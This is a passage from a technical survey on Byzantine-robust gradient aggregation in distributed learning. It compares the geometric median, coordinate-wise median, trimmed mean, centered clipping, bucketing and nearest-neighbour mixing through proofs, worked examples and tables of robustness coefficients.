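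The geometric median, unlike Krum's output, also nearly coincides with the average in high-dimensional Gaussian noise. All workers are then almost equally far from the centre, so their Weiszfeld weights are almost equal.

Skewed noise moves the geometric median only slightly away from the mean if the noise is spread over many independent directions. Minsker and Strawn show that the two differ by at most one standard deviation, computed from the summed variance of all coordinates. For large classes of continuous distributions, they replace this bound with a constant times the standard deviation in the most variable direction. If each worker sends 100 independent coordinates, each equal to 1 with probability 0.4 and 0 otherwise, the geometric median is about 0.399 in each coordinate, close to the mean of 0.4. With only one coordinate, it would be 0.

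The bias returns when whole gradients fall into groups, as they do when workers hold different kinds of data, and larger batches can then make it worse. Suppose 60% of the workers have a true gradient of 0 in one coordinate and 40% have a true gradient of 1, while Gaussian noise of total standard deviation s is spread over many other coordinates. The balance condition gives the following outputs in the coordinate where the groups differ.

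| Noise s | Output (honest average 0.4) |
|---|---|
| 3 | 0.397 |
| 0.3 | 0.24 |
| 0.1 | 0.09 |

Strong noise makes all workers about equally distant from the output, so a minority worker counts almost as much as a majority worker. Making the batch a hundred times larger reduces s from 3 to 0.3 and moves the output towards the majority's value. Large batches therefore remedy skewed sampling noise, but not differences in the workers' data.

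### Attackers in Gaussian noise

Symmetric noise does not prevent the error of order δ√d that Lai and colleagues found. In their example, the honest vectors have Gaussian noise of variance 1 in every coordinate except the first, where they are all 0. A fraction δ of attackers sits far out along the first axis. If the median moves a distance t along this axis, each honest worker pulls it back with a force of about t/√(t² + d), because the noise in the other coordinates has a length of about √d. The attackers each pull with a force of 1. The median therefore settles where

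(1 − δ) · t/√(t² + d) = δ, which gives t² = δ²d/(1 − 2δ).

For small δ, the error t is about δ√d. *Robust Estimators in High Dimensions without the Computational Intractability* (2016) states the same rate for finite samples when the sample size is at least of order d/δ². The best achievable error is of order δ in any dimension. *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics* (2019) notes that Tukey's median, which limits the error in the worst direction, attains this order, but the best known algorithms for computing it take time exponential in d.

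The comparison with δρ² is much more favourable. Here ρ² is about 2d, so t² equals cδρ² with

c = δ/(2(1 − 2δ)).

This is 0.06 for δ = 0.1 and 0.005 for δ = 0.01. With many workers, other attacks do little better, because f pulls of length 1 never add up to more than f. In Gaussian noise, the geometric median therefore meets the criterion easily, and its error shrinks with δ² instead of δ. The factor of √d that concerns statisticians does not make it fail the criterion, because ρ² also grows with the dimension.

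## The coordinate-wise median and the trimmed mean

The coordinate-wise median and the coordinate-wise trimmed mean, both analysed by Yin and colleagues in 2018, aggregate each parameter separately, whereas Krum and the geometric median use distances between whole vectors. For each parameter, the server sorts the n values it received. The median takes the middle value, or the midpoint of the two middle values if n is even. The trimmed mean discards the f largest and the f smallest values and averages the remaining n − 2f.

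### The six workers again

The table applies both rules, with f = 1, to the six-worker example in which the Byzantine worker F sends (10, 0).

| Coordinate | Sorted values | Median | Trimmed mean | Honest average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0, 0, 1, 2, 3, 10 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| Second | 0, 0, 0, 1, 2, 3 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.2 |

The squared error is 0.58 for the median and 0.29 for the trimmed mean. Neither output is a vector that any worker sent. The trimmed mean also discards values from different workers in different coordinates. It drops F's 10 in the first coordinate and E's honest 3 in the second.

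F does the most damage by sending very negative numbers in both coordinates. The median then returns (0.5, 0.5), with a squared error of 0.98, and the trimmed mean returns (0.75, 0.75), with a squared error of 0.41. These results are the same whether F sends −10 or −10,000. *Heterogeneity-calibrated Byzantine-robust distributed composite quantile regression* (2026) explains why for the trimmed mean. Only Byzantine values can lie above every honest value, and there are at most f of them, so the server discards them all. The same holds at the lower end, so every remaining value lies within the honest range.

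### What Yin and colleagues proved

Yin and colleagues studied the case where every worker holds N training examples from the same distribution and computes its gradient on all N. For strongly convex losses, they bounded the distance between the trained parameters and the best ones. The table omits constants, logarithmic factors and the dependence on the number of parameters.

| | Median | Trimmed mean |
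|---|---|---|
| Distance from the optimum | δ/√N + 1/√(nN) + 1/N | δ/√N + 1/√(nN) |
| Assumption about gradient noise | Bounded variance, and bounded skewness in each coordinate | Sub-exponential in each coordinate |
| Does the server need a bound on δ? | No | Yes |

They also proved that no algorithm can improve on δ/√N + 1/√(nN). The median's bound exceeds this limit by the extra 1/N term, which comes from skewness. The absolute skewness of a random number X with mean μ and standard deviation σ is E|X − μ|³/σ³, and the theorem assumes that it is at most some number S. Averaging N examples shrinks both the standard deviation and the lopsidedness of the distribution by a factor of √N. The gap between the median and the mean is roughly the product of the two, so it shrinks like 1/N, and adding workers does not reduce it.

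The trimmed mean avoids this term but needs thinner tails. They must be sub-exponential, which means roughly that large values become exponentially rare, so all moments are finite. The density 3/x⁴ from the earlier examples violates both assumptions because its third moment is infinite.

These results are consistent with the median's failure on the criterion. The honest spread ρ² is of order 1/N here, so the criterion permits a squared error of order cδ/N. The squared gap due to skewness is of order 1/N², so the median stays within the limit if N is at least of order 1/δ. A server that allows for one attacker in a hundred needs workers with roughly a hundred examples each, and one that allows for one in ten thousand needs roughly ten thousand examples per worker.

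The theorem for the median has another condition, which is easy to overlook:

δ + √(d · log(…)/(n(1 − δ))) + 0.4748 · S/√N < 1/2.

The second term requires at least several times as many workers as parameters, which rules out practically every neural network. Yin and colleagues' experiments did not meet this condition either. They used 40 workers to train a simple classifier with nearly 8,000 parameters on images of handwritten digits. Two of the workers were Byzantine and computed their gradients with each digit y relabelled as 9 − y. Accuracy was 76.8% with plain averaging, 87.2% with the median and 86.9% with the trimmed mean, compared with 88.0% for averaging without attackers. The rules evidently work in some cases the theorem does not cover, though with 1,500 images per worker the noise was also close to symmetric, which suits a median.

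### Sparse gradients

The third term of the condition matters when each worker uses a single example (N = 1). Suppose one coordinate of an honest gradient is 1 with probability 0.4 and 0 otherwise. Its absolute skewness is 1.06, so the third term alone is 0.504, just above the limit of one half.

The coordinate-wise median fails the criterion even when every worker is honest. Suppose there are many workers, and each of the d coordinates of each worker's vector is independently 0 with probability 0.6 and 1 with probability 0.4. About 60% of the values in each coordinate are 0, so the median is the zero vector. The honest average is close to 0.4 in every coordinate, so the squared error is about 0.16d, while ρ² = 0.48d. The criterion therefore requires c ≥ 1/(3δ), as it does for the geometric median in the one-dimensional 60/40 example.

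With many coordinates, however, the geometric median comes close to the average. Krum does worst because it returns a single vector of zeros and ones, which has a squared error of about 0.24d.

The next example changes only how the coordinates depend on each other. 60% of the workers send the zero vector and 40% send a vector of all ones. Each column has the same proportions of zeros and ones as before, and ρ² is still 0.48d. The table gives the squared errors for large d when the server allows for 1% attackers.

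| Rule | Independent coordinates | Two groups of workers |
|---|---|---|
| Krum | 0.24d | 0.16d |
| Geometric median | close to 0 | 0.16d |
| Coordinate-wise median | 0.16d | 0.16d |
| Trimmed mean | 0.000004d | 0.000004d |

The three rules fail for different reasons. Krum fails because it does not average, so the noise of a single worker stays in its output. The geometric median fails when whole vectors split into a majority and a minority, and noise spread over many coordinates makes that split less distinct. The coordinate-wise median takes a separate majority vote on each parameter, so the other parameters cannot affect the result, and high dimension neither helps nor harms it.

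Each failure also has its own remedy. Multi-Krum is the remedy for Krum. For the coordinate-wise median, it helps if each worker averages more examples, but rare features need a lot of them. Some language models, for instance, keep a separate list of parameters for each word, and a training example changes only the lists of the words it contains. If a word occurs in 1% of examples and each mini-batch has fewer than 69 examples, most workers send 0 for that word's parameters, so the median never updates them. For a word in 0.1% of examples, the minimum mini-batch size is 693.

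The criterion allows some of these losses. To tolerate attacks from 1% of workers, a trimmed mean must discard the top 1% of values. If each worker has one example, the trimmed mean therefore also returns 0 for the word that occurs in 1% of examples.

### Where the factor d came from

The coordinate-wise median at first seemed to do much worse than the other rules in high dimensions. Karimireddy and colleagues' bucketing paper averaged the inputs in small random groups before applying each of the three rules. It proved a squared error of order δρ² for Krum and the geometric median, but only the weaker bound dδρ² for the coordinate-wise median. The factor of d makes that bound useless for a model with a billion parameters. They suspected that the factor was an artefact of measuring noise with Euclidean norms, since the median often beat Krum in their experiments.

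The factor of d comes from a loose step in the proof, which uses the variance of the whole vector to bound the error in each coordinate and then adds up the d bounds. If there are 1,000 coordinates, each with variance 1, the vector's variance is 1,000, and counting it once for each coordinate gives a million.

Allouah and colleagues removed the factor in 2023 by using each coordinate's own variance. They showed in a lemma that if a rule handles each coordinate separately, and each of these one-dimensional rules is (f,κ)-robust, then the whole rule is (f,κ)-robust with the same κ.

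The proof takes one line. Write x̂ₖ for the k-th coordinate of the output, and let S be any set of n − f workers with average x̄. Then

‖x̂ − x̄‖² = Σₖ (x̂ₖ − x̄ₖ)² ≤ Σₖ (κ/|S|) Σᵢ (xᵢₖ − x̄ₖ)² = (κ/|S|) Σᵢ ‖xᵢ − x̄‖²,

where i runs over S. The inequality applies the one-dimensional guarantee to every column, and the last step swaps the order of the two sums. Euclidean norms are therefore not to blame. The argument works precisely because squared Euclidean distance is a sum over coordinates.

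In one dimension, the geometric median and the ordinary median are the same, so the coordinate-wise median has the same bound as the geometric median, κ ≤ 4(1 + f/(n − 2f))², in any number of dimensions. Allouah and colleagues point out that an earlier coefficient for the median grew with the smaller of √d and √(n − f).

A similar factor appears in the later paper *Byzantine-Robust Optimization under (L₀, L₁)-Smoothness*, which compares the unsquared error with the honest vectors' mean distance from x̄. Its bound for the coordinate-wise median contains √d, which is again unnecessary. For each honest worker i, let vᵢ be the vector of absolute deviations |xᵢₖ − x̄ₖ|, which has the same norm as xᵢ − x̄. In every coordinate, the median's error is at most a constant times the average of these deviations, so the norm of the error is at most that constant times the norm of the average of the vᵢ.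 By the triangle inequality, the norm of this average is at most the average of the norms ‖vᵢ‖, so the bound doesn't need √d.

Both coordinate-wise rules can still do worse than spectral filtering by a factor of √d, a gap that the criterion does not measure. *Defending Against Saddle Point Attack in Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (2018) refers to this gap when it describes the rules' dependence on d as not optimal.

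### Why the trimmed mean passes

With dimension out of the way, the difference between the two rules is a matter of single columns of numbers. Allouah and colleagues prove that the trimmed mean satisfies

κ ≤ (6f/(n − 2f)) · (1 + f/(n − 2f)).

By the lemma, we only need to prove this for one coordinate. Let K be the set of n − 2f values that the server keeps, S the set of n − f honest values, and yᵢ = xᵢ − x̄ the deviation of each value from the honest average.

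**Cancel what the two sets share.** The honest deviations add up to zero, so subtracting their sum changes nothing:

(n − 2f)(x̂ − x̄) = Σ_K yᵢ − Σ_S yᵢ.

Honest values that the server keeps appear in both sums and cancel. This leaves at most f Byzantine values that the server kept, minus at most 2f honest values that it discarded. The difference has at most 3f terms, so its square is at most 3f times the sum of their squares.

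If q Byzantine values survive trimming, at most f − q Byzantine values are among the f largest, so at least q of the values discarded at the top are honest. The same is true at the bottom. Each surviving Byzantine value can therefore be paired with its own two discarded honest values, one from the top and one from the bottom. Since the survivor lies between them, at least one of the two is at least as far from x̄ as the survivor is. The squared deviations of the surviving Byzantine values therefore add up to no more than those of the discarded honest values, which add up to at most (n − f)V.

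**Combine.** The two steps give

(x̂ − x̄)² ≤ (3f/(n − 2f)²) · 2(n − f)V,

and since (n − f)/(n − 2f) = 1 + f/(n − 2f), this is the stated bound.

The f in front matters most because it counts the terms that fail to cancel. When there are few attackers, the kept values and the honest values nearly coincide. The bound on κ is then about 6f/n, so c stays near 3, and the trimmed mean meets the criterion for any δmax below one half. The median keeps only one or two values from each column, so almost nothing cancels, and its bound stays near 4 even with a single attacker.

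### The exact coefficients

Bareilles and colleagues warn that several published coefficients that researchers took to be tight, including the trimmed mean's, are loose. *Optimal Byzantine-resilient Federated Learning with User-level Differential Privacy* (2026) still uses the constant 6 and calls the rule order-optimal, meaning optimal up to a constant factor. A different argument shows that the trimmed mean is exactly optimal.

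Raising any input never lowers the trimmed mean. The attackers therefore push it highest by sending values above all the honest ones. The server then discards all f attackers at the top and the f smallest honest values at the bottom, and returns the average of the n − 2f largest honest values. Call the excess of this average over x̄ a. Since the honest deviations add up to zero, the f discarded honest values lie below x̄ by an average of (n − 2f)a/f. The mean square of a group of numbers is at least the square of their mean, so

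(n − f)V ≥ (n − 2f)a² + f · ((n − 2f)a/f)² = a²(n − 2f)(n − f)/f.

Solving for a² gives a² ≤ V · f/(n − 2f). By symmetry, the same bound holds for pushing the output down. A trimmed mean set for the right f therefore has a robustness coefficient of at most f/(n − 2f), which is the lowest any rule can achieve. Multi-Krum's coefficient is at least four times as large whenever n > 3f.

The argument also works if the server discards f̂ values at each end when only f workers are Byzantine, with f ≤ f̂. At the top, the server now discards f̂ − f honest values as well, which can only lower the output. The excess is then at most that of the n − f − f̂ largest honest values, and the same calculation gives

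κ ≤ f̂/(n − f − f̂).

This is the lower bound that *Trade-off in Estimating the Number of Byzantine Clients in Federated Learning* proves for any aggregation rule configured for f̂ attackers.

For even n, the median is the trimmed mean with f̂ = n/2 − 1, so the formula also gives the median's exact coefficient. The table compares the two rules for 100 workers.

| Byzantine workers f | Trimmed mean, Allouah and colleagues' bound | Trimmed mean, exact | Median, Allouah and colleagues' bound | Median, exact |
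|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.062 | 0.010 | 4.08 | 0.98 |
| 10 | 0.84 | 0.125 | 5.06 | 1.20 |

Between one attacker and ten, the ratio of the two exact coefficients falls from 96 to less than ten.

### From the average to the median

The trimmed mean is the plain average when nothing is trimmed and the median when nearly everything is. For 100 workers and one actual attacker, the coefficient grows as follows.

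| Values discarded at each end | Values averaged | κ with one attacker |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98 | 0.010 |
| 10 | 80 | 0.11 |
| 20 | 60 | 0.25 |
| 40 | 20 | 0.68 |
| 49 (the median) | 2 | 0.98 |

With one attacker among 100 workers, discarding the largest and smallest values in each coordinate stops the attacker from moving the mean arbitrarily far and still averages 98% of the values. Discarding more values protects against additional attackers, who may not be present, but also removes more honest workers' values from the average. The median suits an operator who expects 49 attackers among 100 workers, and no rule has a better coefficient for that case. It fails the (δ,c) criterion because it discards just as many values when there is only one attacker.

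Karimireddy and colleagues saw a difference of this kind in training. They divided images of handwritten digits among 16 honest workers, made each class half as common as the one before, and had each worker use one image per step. The rules based on the median and the geometric median reached at most 75% accuracy, the share of the two most common classes. The trimmed mean was not limited to 75%. How strongly this result supports trimming depends on how many attackers the rule was set to tolerate, since a trimmed mean set for none is the plain average. The trimmed mean also does poorly under some attacks, despite its optimal coefficient.

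## Rules built to meet the criterion: centered clipping, bucketing and nearest-neighbour mixing

In 2021, before the trimmed mean and Multi-Krum had been proved to meet the criterion, Karimireddy and colleagues believed that most existing rules failed it and wondered whether any rule could meet it. They showed that one could by introducing a new rule, centered clipping. Two other methods, bucketing and nearest-neighbour mixing, keep Krum and the medians but first average the workers' vectors in small or large groups.

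### Centered clipping

The server starts from a guess v of the honest average, usually the output of the previous round. If the difference xᵢ − v is longer than a radius τ, the server shortens it to length τ. It then moves v by the average of all n differences:

new v = v + (1/n) · Σ (xᵢ − v) · min(1, τ/‖xᵢ − v‖).

The server can repeat this step, but by default it takes only one per round.

In the six-worker example, let v = (1, 1) and τ = 3. The five honest differences are all shorter than 3 and add up to (1, 1). The Byzantine worker F sends (10, 0), so its difference is (9, −1), which has length about 9.06. The server shortens it to (2.98, −0.33). The six differences now add up to (3.98, 0.67) and their average is (0.66, 0.11), so the new v is (1.66, 1.11). Its squared error is 0.22, compared with about 2.2 for the plain average. F can never move the output by more than τ/6 = 0.5, and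 the largest squared error it can cause from this starting point is 0.30.

More steps help only if the original guess is far from the honest average. Here it was already close, so a second step would raise the error from 0.22 to 0.33, because each step lets F push the estimate again.

The behavior of centered clipping depends on its radius. With an infinite radius, one step gives the plain average from any starting point. With a tiny radius and many steps, every input has an equally strong effect on each step, as in the balance condition for the geometric median. *Secure Distributed Training at Scale* (2021) describes centered clipping as a smooth transition between the average and the geometric median.

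One step takes time proportional to nd, about the same as averaging. Karimireddy and colleagues note that the step also works with secure aggregation, because it is a sum over workers. But each worker then has to clip its own vector, and a Byzantine worker might not do so.

### How the radius balances three errors

If every honest vector were within ρ of v, the server could clip at ρ without changing any of them. The attackers could then move the result only by about δρ, for a squared error of order δ²ρ², which is better than the criterion requires. But ρ² only bounds an expected squared distance, so a few honest vectors may be much farther from v, and clipping at ρ would shorten them.

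The proof by Karimireddy and colleagues therefore divides the error into three parts. Let μ be the expectation of the honest vectors, and suppose the expected squared distance from v to μ is at most B².

- **Bias.** Clipping affects only differences longer than τ. It shortens each of these by less than its length ‖xᵢ − v‖, which is at most ‖xᵢ − v‖²/τ. The honest average therefore shifts by something of order (ρ² + B²)/τ.
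- **Variance.** The honest vectors still contain sampling noise. Clipping doesn't increase it, so it contributes at most about 2δρ², whatever the radius.
- **Push.** Each Byzantine vector ends up within τ of v and has a weight of 1/n, so together they move the output by something of order δ(τ + B).

A larger radius τ reduces the bias and increases the push. If B is about as large as ρ, the squared bias is of order ρ⁴/τ² and the squared push is of order δ²τ². Both are of order δρ² when τ is about ρ/√δ. The table gives the proof's bounds, including constants, for ρ = B = 1 and δ = 0.01.

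| Radius τ | Bias | Variance | Push | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.23 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 2.28 |
| 21 | 0.13 | 0.04 | 0.12 | 0.28 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 2.67 | 2.71 |

If the server could copy one honest worker's vector, its expected squared error would be at most 1 here, so the guarantee is useful only for radii near the middle row. At a radius of 21, the server clips hardly any honest vectors. The paper's printed formula for the radius gives about 35, which appears to be a mistake, because the constants in the proof require the smaller value.

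### What c = 4000 is worth

Karimireddy and colleagues prove that if δ is at most 0.1 and the honest vectors are independent and identically distributed, then after l steps

E‖v_l − x̄‖² ≤ 3 · (9.7δ)^l · E‖v₀ − x̄‖² + 4000δρ².

The first term approaches zero as the server takes more steps, so centered clipping meets the criterion with δmax = 0.1 and c = 4000. At δ = 0.1, however, each step reduces the term by only 3%, and the paper prescribes about 800 steps for a starting point at a squared distance of 100ρ².

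*Secure Distributed Training at Scale* calls the rule optimal "neglecting numerical constants", but the constant is large. At δ = 0.1 the guarantee permits a squared error of 400ρ². The guarantee is better than that of copying one honest vector only if δ is below 1/4,000, which requires more than 4,000 workers if even one is an attacker.

A single step from a good starting point has a much better guarantee. If v is independent of the current vectors, the expected squared distance from μ after one step is at most 8δB² + 22δρ², or 30δρ² if B = ρ. If the distance is measured from x̄ instead, the constant is below 48. This guarantee is better than the one for copying an honest vector when fewer than about 2% of the workers are Byzantine. In training, v is the previous output, which is likely to be close to μ if the gradient changes slowly. The independence assumption is more doubtful when workers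 use momentum, because their vectors in consecutive rounds contain many of the same past gradients.

The constant grows from 30 to 4,000 because the proof has to construct a good, independent starting point. It divides the workers at random into two groups. Repeated clipping on two thirds of the vectors brings v to within an expected squared distance of 154ρ². One further step uses the remaining third, where the Byzantine fraction could be as high as 3δ, and leads to

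24δ · 154ρ² + 66δρ² = 3,762δρ².

The rest comes from switching from μ to x̄. Most of the constant 3,762 comes from the number 154, which is the coefficient of ρ² in the bound 5ρ²/(1 − 9.7δ) at δ = 0.1. At δ = 0.01 the bound is only about 5.5ρ², and the same calculation gives a constant of about 200.

The algorithm itself uses all n vectors in every step, without dividing the workers. Karimireddy and colleagues call the division a technicality and expect the undivided version to have a similar guarantee, but their theorem does not cover it. *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Online Learning* (2023) adapts the analysis to fixed vectors and obtains 8,000 times the Byzantine fraction times ζ², where ζ² bounds the squared distance from the mean. This matches the theorem's constant, since ρ² corresponds to 2ζ².

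### The search for an adaptive radius

The larger practical difficulty is that the clipping radius τ depends on ρ, so centered clipping fails the agnostic form of the criterion, in which the server knows only δ. In their bucketing paper, Karimireddy and colleagues set τ = 10/(1 − β), where β is the momentum coefficient, which gives a radius of 100 for β = 0.9. They divide by 1 − β because their software sums past gradients instead of averaging them, which makes the vectors longer. They called how to make the radius adapt automatically an important open question.

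Most later proposals that address it come from decentralised training, where there is no server and each worker clips its neighbours' vectors around its own. In *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Learning via ClippedGossip* (2022), each worker sorts its neighbours by distance and sets the squared clipping radius τ² to a weighted sum of the squared distances to the closest ones. The resulting radius is usually slightly below the theoretical one, so it limits attackers more tightly but slows training a little.

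*Byzantine-Robust Gossip* (2024) points out that a worker cannot compute the theoretical radius without knowing which of its neighbours are honest. The paper offers a different clipping rule that workers can compute, and gives a proof for it. *Unified Breakdown Analysis for Byzantine Robust Gossip* (2024) adds that the theoretical radius is the one that minimises the sum of the bias and push bounds, so the practical rule from 2022 must have a weaker guarantee under this analysis.

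*Adaptive Gradient Clipping for Robust Federated Learning* (2024) studies clipping around zero. It proves that clipping all vectors to the same maximum length never increases the honest vectors' empirical variance V, and bounds the resulting bias separately.

A simple adaptive radius works when the server is given f. Let τ be the distance from v to the (2f + 1)-th farthest input, and let M be the honest workers' mean squared distance from v, which equals V + ‖v − x̄‖².

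At least f + 1 of the 2f + 1 farthest inputs are honest, and each is at least τ away from v, so (f + 1)τ² ≤ (n − f)M. The push is therefore at most (f/n)τ ≤ √(δM). At most 2f inputs are farther away than τ. The total length of any 2f honest differences is at most √(2f(n − f)M), so clipping them shifts the output by at most √(2δM). The Byzantine workers also take up a share δ of the average, which leaves a part δ(v − x̄) of the original error in place. Altogether,

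‖new v − x̄‖ ≤ 2.42 · √(δM) + δ‖v − x̄‖.

If the expected squared distance from v to x̄ is at most ρ², one step satisfies the criterion's inequality with a c below 11 for all δ up to 0.1. Repeated steps work from any starting point as long as 2.42√δ + δ is below 1, which holds for δ up to almost 0.13. In the limit of many steps, c is about 5 at δ = 0.01 and 17 at δ = 0.05. The argument uses all the vectors in every step, does not need ρ, and holds when the workers' data differ. In the six-worker example, this clipping radius is 1.41, and one step from (1, 1) gives a squared error of 0.05 when F sends (10, 0).

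### Bucketing

Bucketing prepares the vectors for an existing rule. In every round, the server shuffles the n vectors at random, divides them into buckets of s, averages each bucket, and applies Krum or a median to the n/s averages. Allouah and colleagues note that this resembles the older median-of-means estimator from statistics. In the first version of the bucketing paper, the server copied each vector s times and formed n buckets. The current version requires less computation because the rule receives fewer inputs.

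Averaging makes the honest inputs more alike. Take two buckets with only honest workers, and pair up their members. The difference between the bucket averages is then 1/s times the sum of s differences of the form a − b. Each of these has an expected squared length of at most ρ² under the criterion's assumptions. For two different pairs, the dot product is

(a − b)·(a′ − b′) = a·a′ − a·b′ − b·a′ + b·b′.

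Because the shuffle is random, all four products on the right have the same expectation, so they cancel. Only the s squared lengths remain, so the expected squared distance between the two averages is at most sρ²/s² = ρ²/s. This argument doesn't require the workers to have the same data, so bucketing also reduces variation caused by differences in their data, which larger mini-batches cannot do.

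The drawback of bucketing is a larger Byzantine fraction. One attacker corrupts the whole bucket it lands in, so f attackers can corrupt up to f of the n/s buckets, a fraction of sδ.

Suppose the base rule has a coefficient κ that stays bounded as long as the Byzantine fraction is at most δmax. Its squared error after bucketing is then about (κ/2)ρ²/s. The server should make s as large as it can without letting sδ exceed δmax, so it sets s = ⌊δmax/δ⌋, where the brackets mean rounding down. Ignoring the rounding,

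(κ/2) · ρ²/s = (κ/(2δmax)) · δρ².

The factor κ/(2δmax) does not depend on δ, so the combined rule meets the criterion. The base rule's error relative to its own inputs is no better than before, but the inputs are closer together when attackers are rare.

With 1,000 workers, one possible attacker and δmax = 1/4, the server forms four buckets of 250. In the example where honest workers send +1 or −1, each honest bucket's average is typically about 0.06 from zero, so Krum and the medians return a value close to zero instead of +1 or −1.

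The table shows the largest δmax that the bucketing paper proves for each rule, and the constant c when δmax is set to 0.2. The last column uses the sharper bounds on κ for Krum and the two medians, and includes the small difference between x̄ and the average of the honest buckets.

| Base rule | δmax in the bucketing paper | c from its proof | c from sharper bounds, about |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | below 1/4 | 133 | 20 |
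| Geometric median | below 1/2 | 56 | 5 |
| Coordinate-wise median | below 1/2 | 56d | 4 |

The bucketing paper's formula for the geometric median would give 17, but the last step of its proof is missing a square. The lower δmax for Krum is also a limitation of the proof. The bound ρ² applies to workers chosen in advance, but Krum's choice of worker depends on the vectors. Karimireddy and colleagues found a way around this problem that works only if fewer than a quarter of the inputs are Byzantine. Allouah and colleagues later avoided the problem by bounding Krum's error for fixed vectors, which extends the range to any Byzantine fraction below one half.

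Rounding can nearly double these constants. If δmax = 0.2 and 11% of workers are Byzantine, then δmax/δ is about 1.8, which rounds down to s = 1, and bucketing leaves the vectors unchanged.

Bucketing costs almost nothing and can even save time. With 100 workers and s = 2, Krum needs 1,225 distances instead of 4,950.

### Nearest-neighbour mixing

Allouah and colleagues proposed a deterministic fix. The server replaces each input xᵢ with yᵢ, the average of the n − f inputs closest to it, including xᵢ itself. It then applies the base rule to y₁, …, yₙ.

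In the six-worker example, each input has five nearest neighbours, counting itself. When F sends (10, 0), it is the farthest input from every honest worker, so all five honest workers get the same mixed vector, (1.2, 1.2), which is the honest average. Krum and both medians then return exactly this vector. If F sends (0.5, 0.5), it replaces the honest outlier E in most of the averages. Five of the six mixed vectors are then (0.7, 0.7), and the squared error is 0.5, as with Multi-Krum.

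To see why mixing works in general, compare yᵢ with x̄ for an honest worker i. Both are averages of n − f inputs. The inputs they share cancel, which leaves at most f on each side. We can measure these from xᵢ, since subtracting the same vector on both sides changes nothing. The neighbours are by definition the inputs nearest to xᵢ, so their squared distances from it add up to no more than those of the honest vectors. This gives

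‖yᵢ − x̄‖² ≤ (4f/(n − f)²) · Σ ‖xⱼ − xᵢ‖², summed over the honest workers j.

The mean squared distance between pairs of honest workers is 2V. Averaging the inequality over all honest i therefore shows that the mixed honest vectors have a mean squared distance from x̄ of at most

(8f/(n − f)) · V.

This quantity is the sum of two parts, the variance of the mixed honest vectors and the squared distance of their average from x̄. The base rule multiplies the variance by at most κ, and combining the two parts gives a new coefficient

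κ′ ≤ (8f/(n − f)) · (κ + 1).

For any rule whose κ stays bounded, κ′ is proportional to f/n when attackers are rare, so the combination meets the criterion. For Krum, the corresponding c is about 28 when δ is small. The table applies Allouah and colleagues' bound for Krum to 100 workers.

| Byzantine workers f | Krum alone, at most | Krum after mixing, at most | Any robust rule after mixing, at least |
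|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.06 | 0.57 | 0.04 |
| 5 | 6.33 | 3.09 | 0.22 |
| 10 | 6.75 | 6.89 | 0.50 |

Mixing makes Krum's guarantee more than ten times better with one attacker, but slightly worse with ten. Mixing may still help against ten attackers, because both guarantees are upper bounds. The real coefficient could be as low as 0.50 after mixing, while it is at least 1.25 for Krum alone.

The last column comes from the inputs that Bareilles and colleagues used against Multi-Krum, with f honest workers at −1, the other honest workers at 0 and the attackers just below 1. For each worker at 0 and each attacker, the n − f nearest neighbours are the workers at 0 and the attackers, so n − f of the mixed values are identical, at almost f/(n − f). Any rule with a finite coefficient has to return that value. The honest average is −f/(n − f), which gives κ′ ≥ 4f/(n − 2f).

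This is four times the limit for all rules. The trimmed mean reaches that limit without mixing, so mixing makes its worst case at least four times worse. Allouah and colleagues still recommend mixing before the trimmed mean because of their experiments, and suspect that an average-case analysis would explain the benefit.

### The dispute over random shuffling

Allouah and colleagues object that bucketing's guarantee holds only on average over the shuffles. An unlucky shuffle can put similar vectors into the same buckets, and the bucket averages are then as far apart as the original vectors. They add that this randomness remains even if every worker computes its gradient on all its data, which removes SGD's usual source of randomness. The guarantee for nearest-neighbour mixing holds for every set of inputs.

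In a small example, seven honest workers and one attacker send values to a server. The honest workers send three 1s and four 0s, so their average is 3/7. The server uses the median alone, with buckets of two, or after nearest-neighbour mixing. The attacker sees the shuffle before sending the value that maximizes the squared error.

| Method | Squared error, average over shuffles | Squared error, worst shuffle |
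|---|---|---|
| Median alone | 0.184 | 0.184 |
| Median with bucketing | 0.063 | 0.184 |
| Median after mixing | 0.082 | 0.082 |

Bucketing has the lowest average error. But in 3 of 35 equally likely cases, one of the three buckets without the attacker contains two 1s and the other two contain only 0s, and bucketing does not help. Mixing's error is slightly higher than bucketing's average but never exceeds 0.082.

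The attacker in this example already knows the shuffle, so the average of 0.063 includes the damage from unlucky rounds. More generally, if the base rule has a bounded κ, bucketing's guarantee holds even when the attackers know the shuffle. This is because the bound on the base rule's error holds for any Byzantine vectors, and the spread of the honest buckets doesn't depend on what the attackers send. However, the server must shuffle independently of which workers are Byzantine, and reshuffle every round. If it kept the same buckets throughout training, an unlucky division would distort every step.

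Definition C requires only a bound on the expected error, which bucketing provides. The convergence proofs in both of Karimireddy and colleagues' papers add up expected squared errors over all rounds, so a few bad rounds among thousands matter little. The objection is much stronger for someone who aggregates only once or needs a bound for each individual round.

Nearest-neighbour mixing takes time of order dn², compared with dn for forming buckets. The server has to compute the distance between every pair of vectors, as it does for Krum, and then form n large averages. Allouah and colleagues consider this acceptable because Krum and Multi-Krum also take time of order dn², and because the time grows only linearly in d. They suggest using approximate nearest-neighbour searches to speed up mixing, but their proof assumes that the server finds the exact neighbours.

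## What the criterion predicts about training, and what it misses

The criterion limits the error of a single round, but an operator cares about the model that comes out after thousands of rounds. One inequality connects the two. Let g be the gradient of the average loss over the honest workers' data, and suppose that g changes by at most L times the distance the parameters move. If the server takes a step of size η ≤ 1/L along its output x̂, then

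new loss ≤ old loss − (η/2)‖g‖² + (η/2)‖x̂ − g‖².

The loss therefore falls whenever x̂ is closer to g than zero is. Let Δ be the gap between the starting loss and the lowest possible loss. Adding up the inequality over T rounds gives

average of ‖g‖² ≤ 2Δ/(ηT) + average of ‖x̂ − g‖².

The term 2Δ/(ηT) approaches zero as training continues, which leaves the average squared error per round. If that error is small, training spends most rounds where the loss is nearly flat. This does not guarantee an accurate model, because a loss can also be flat far from its minimum.

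### Sampling noise and worker momentum

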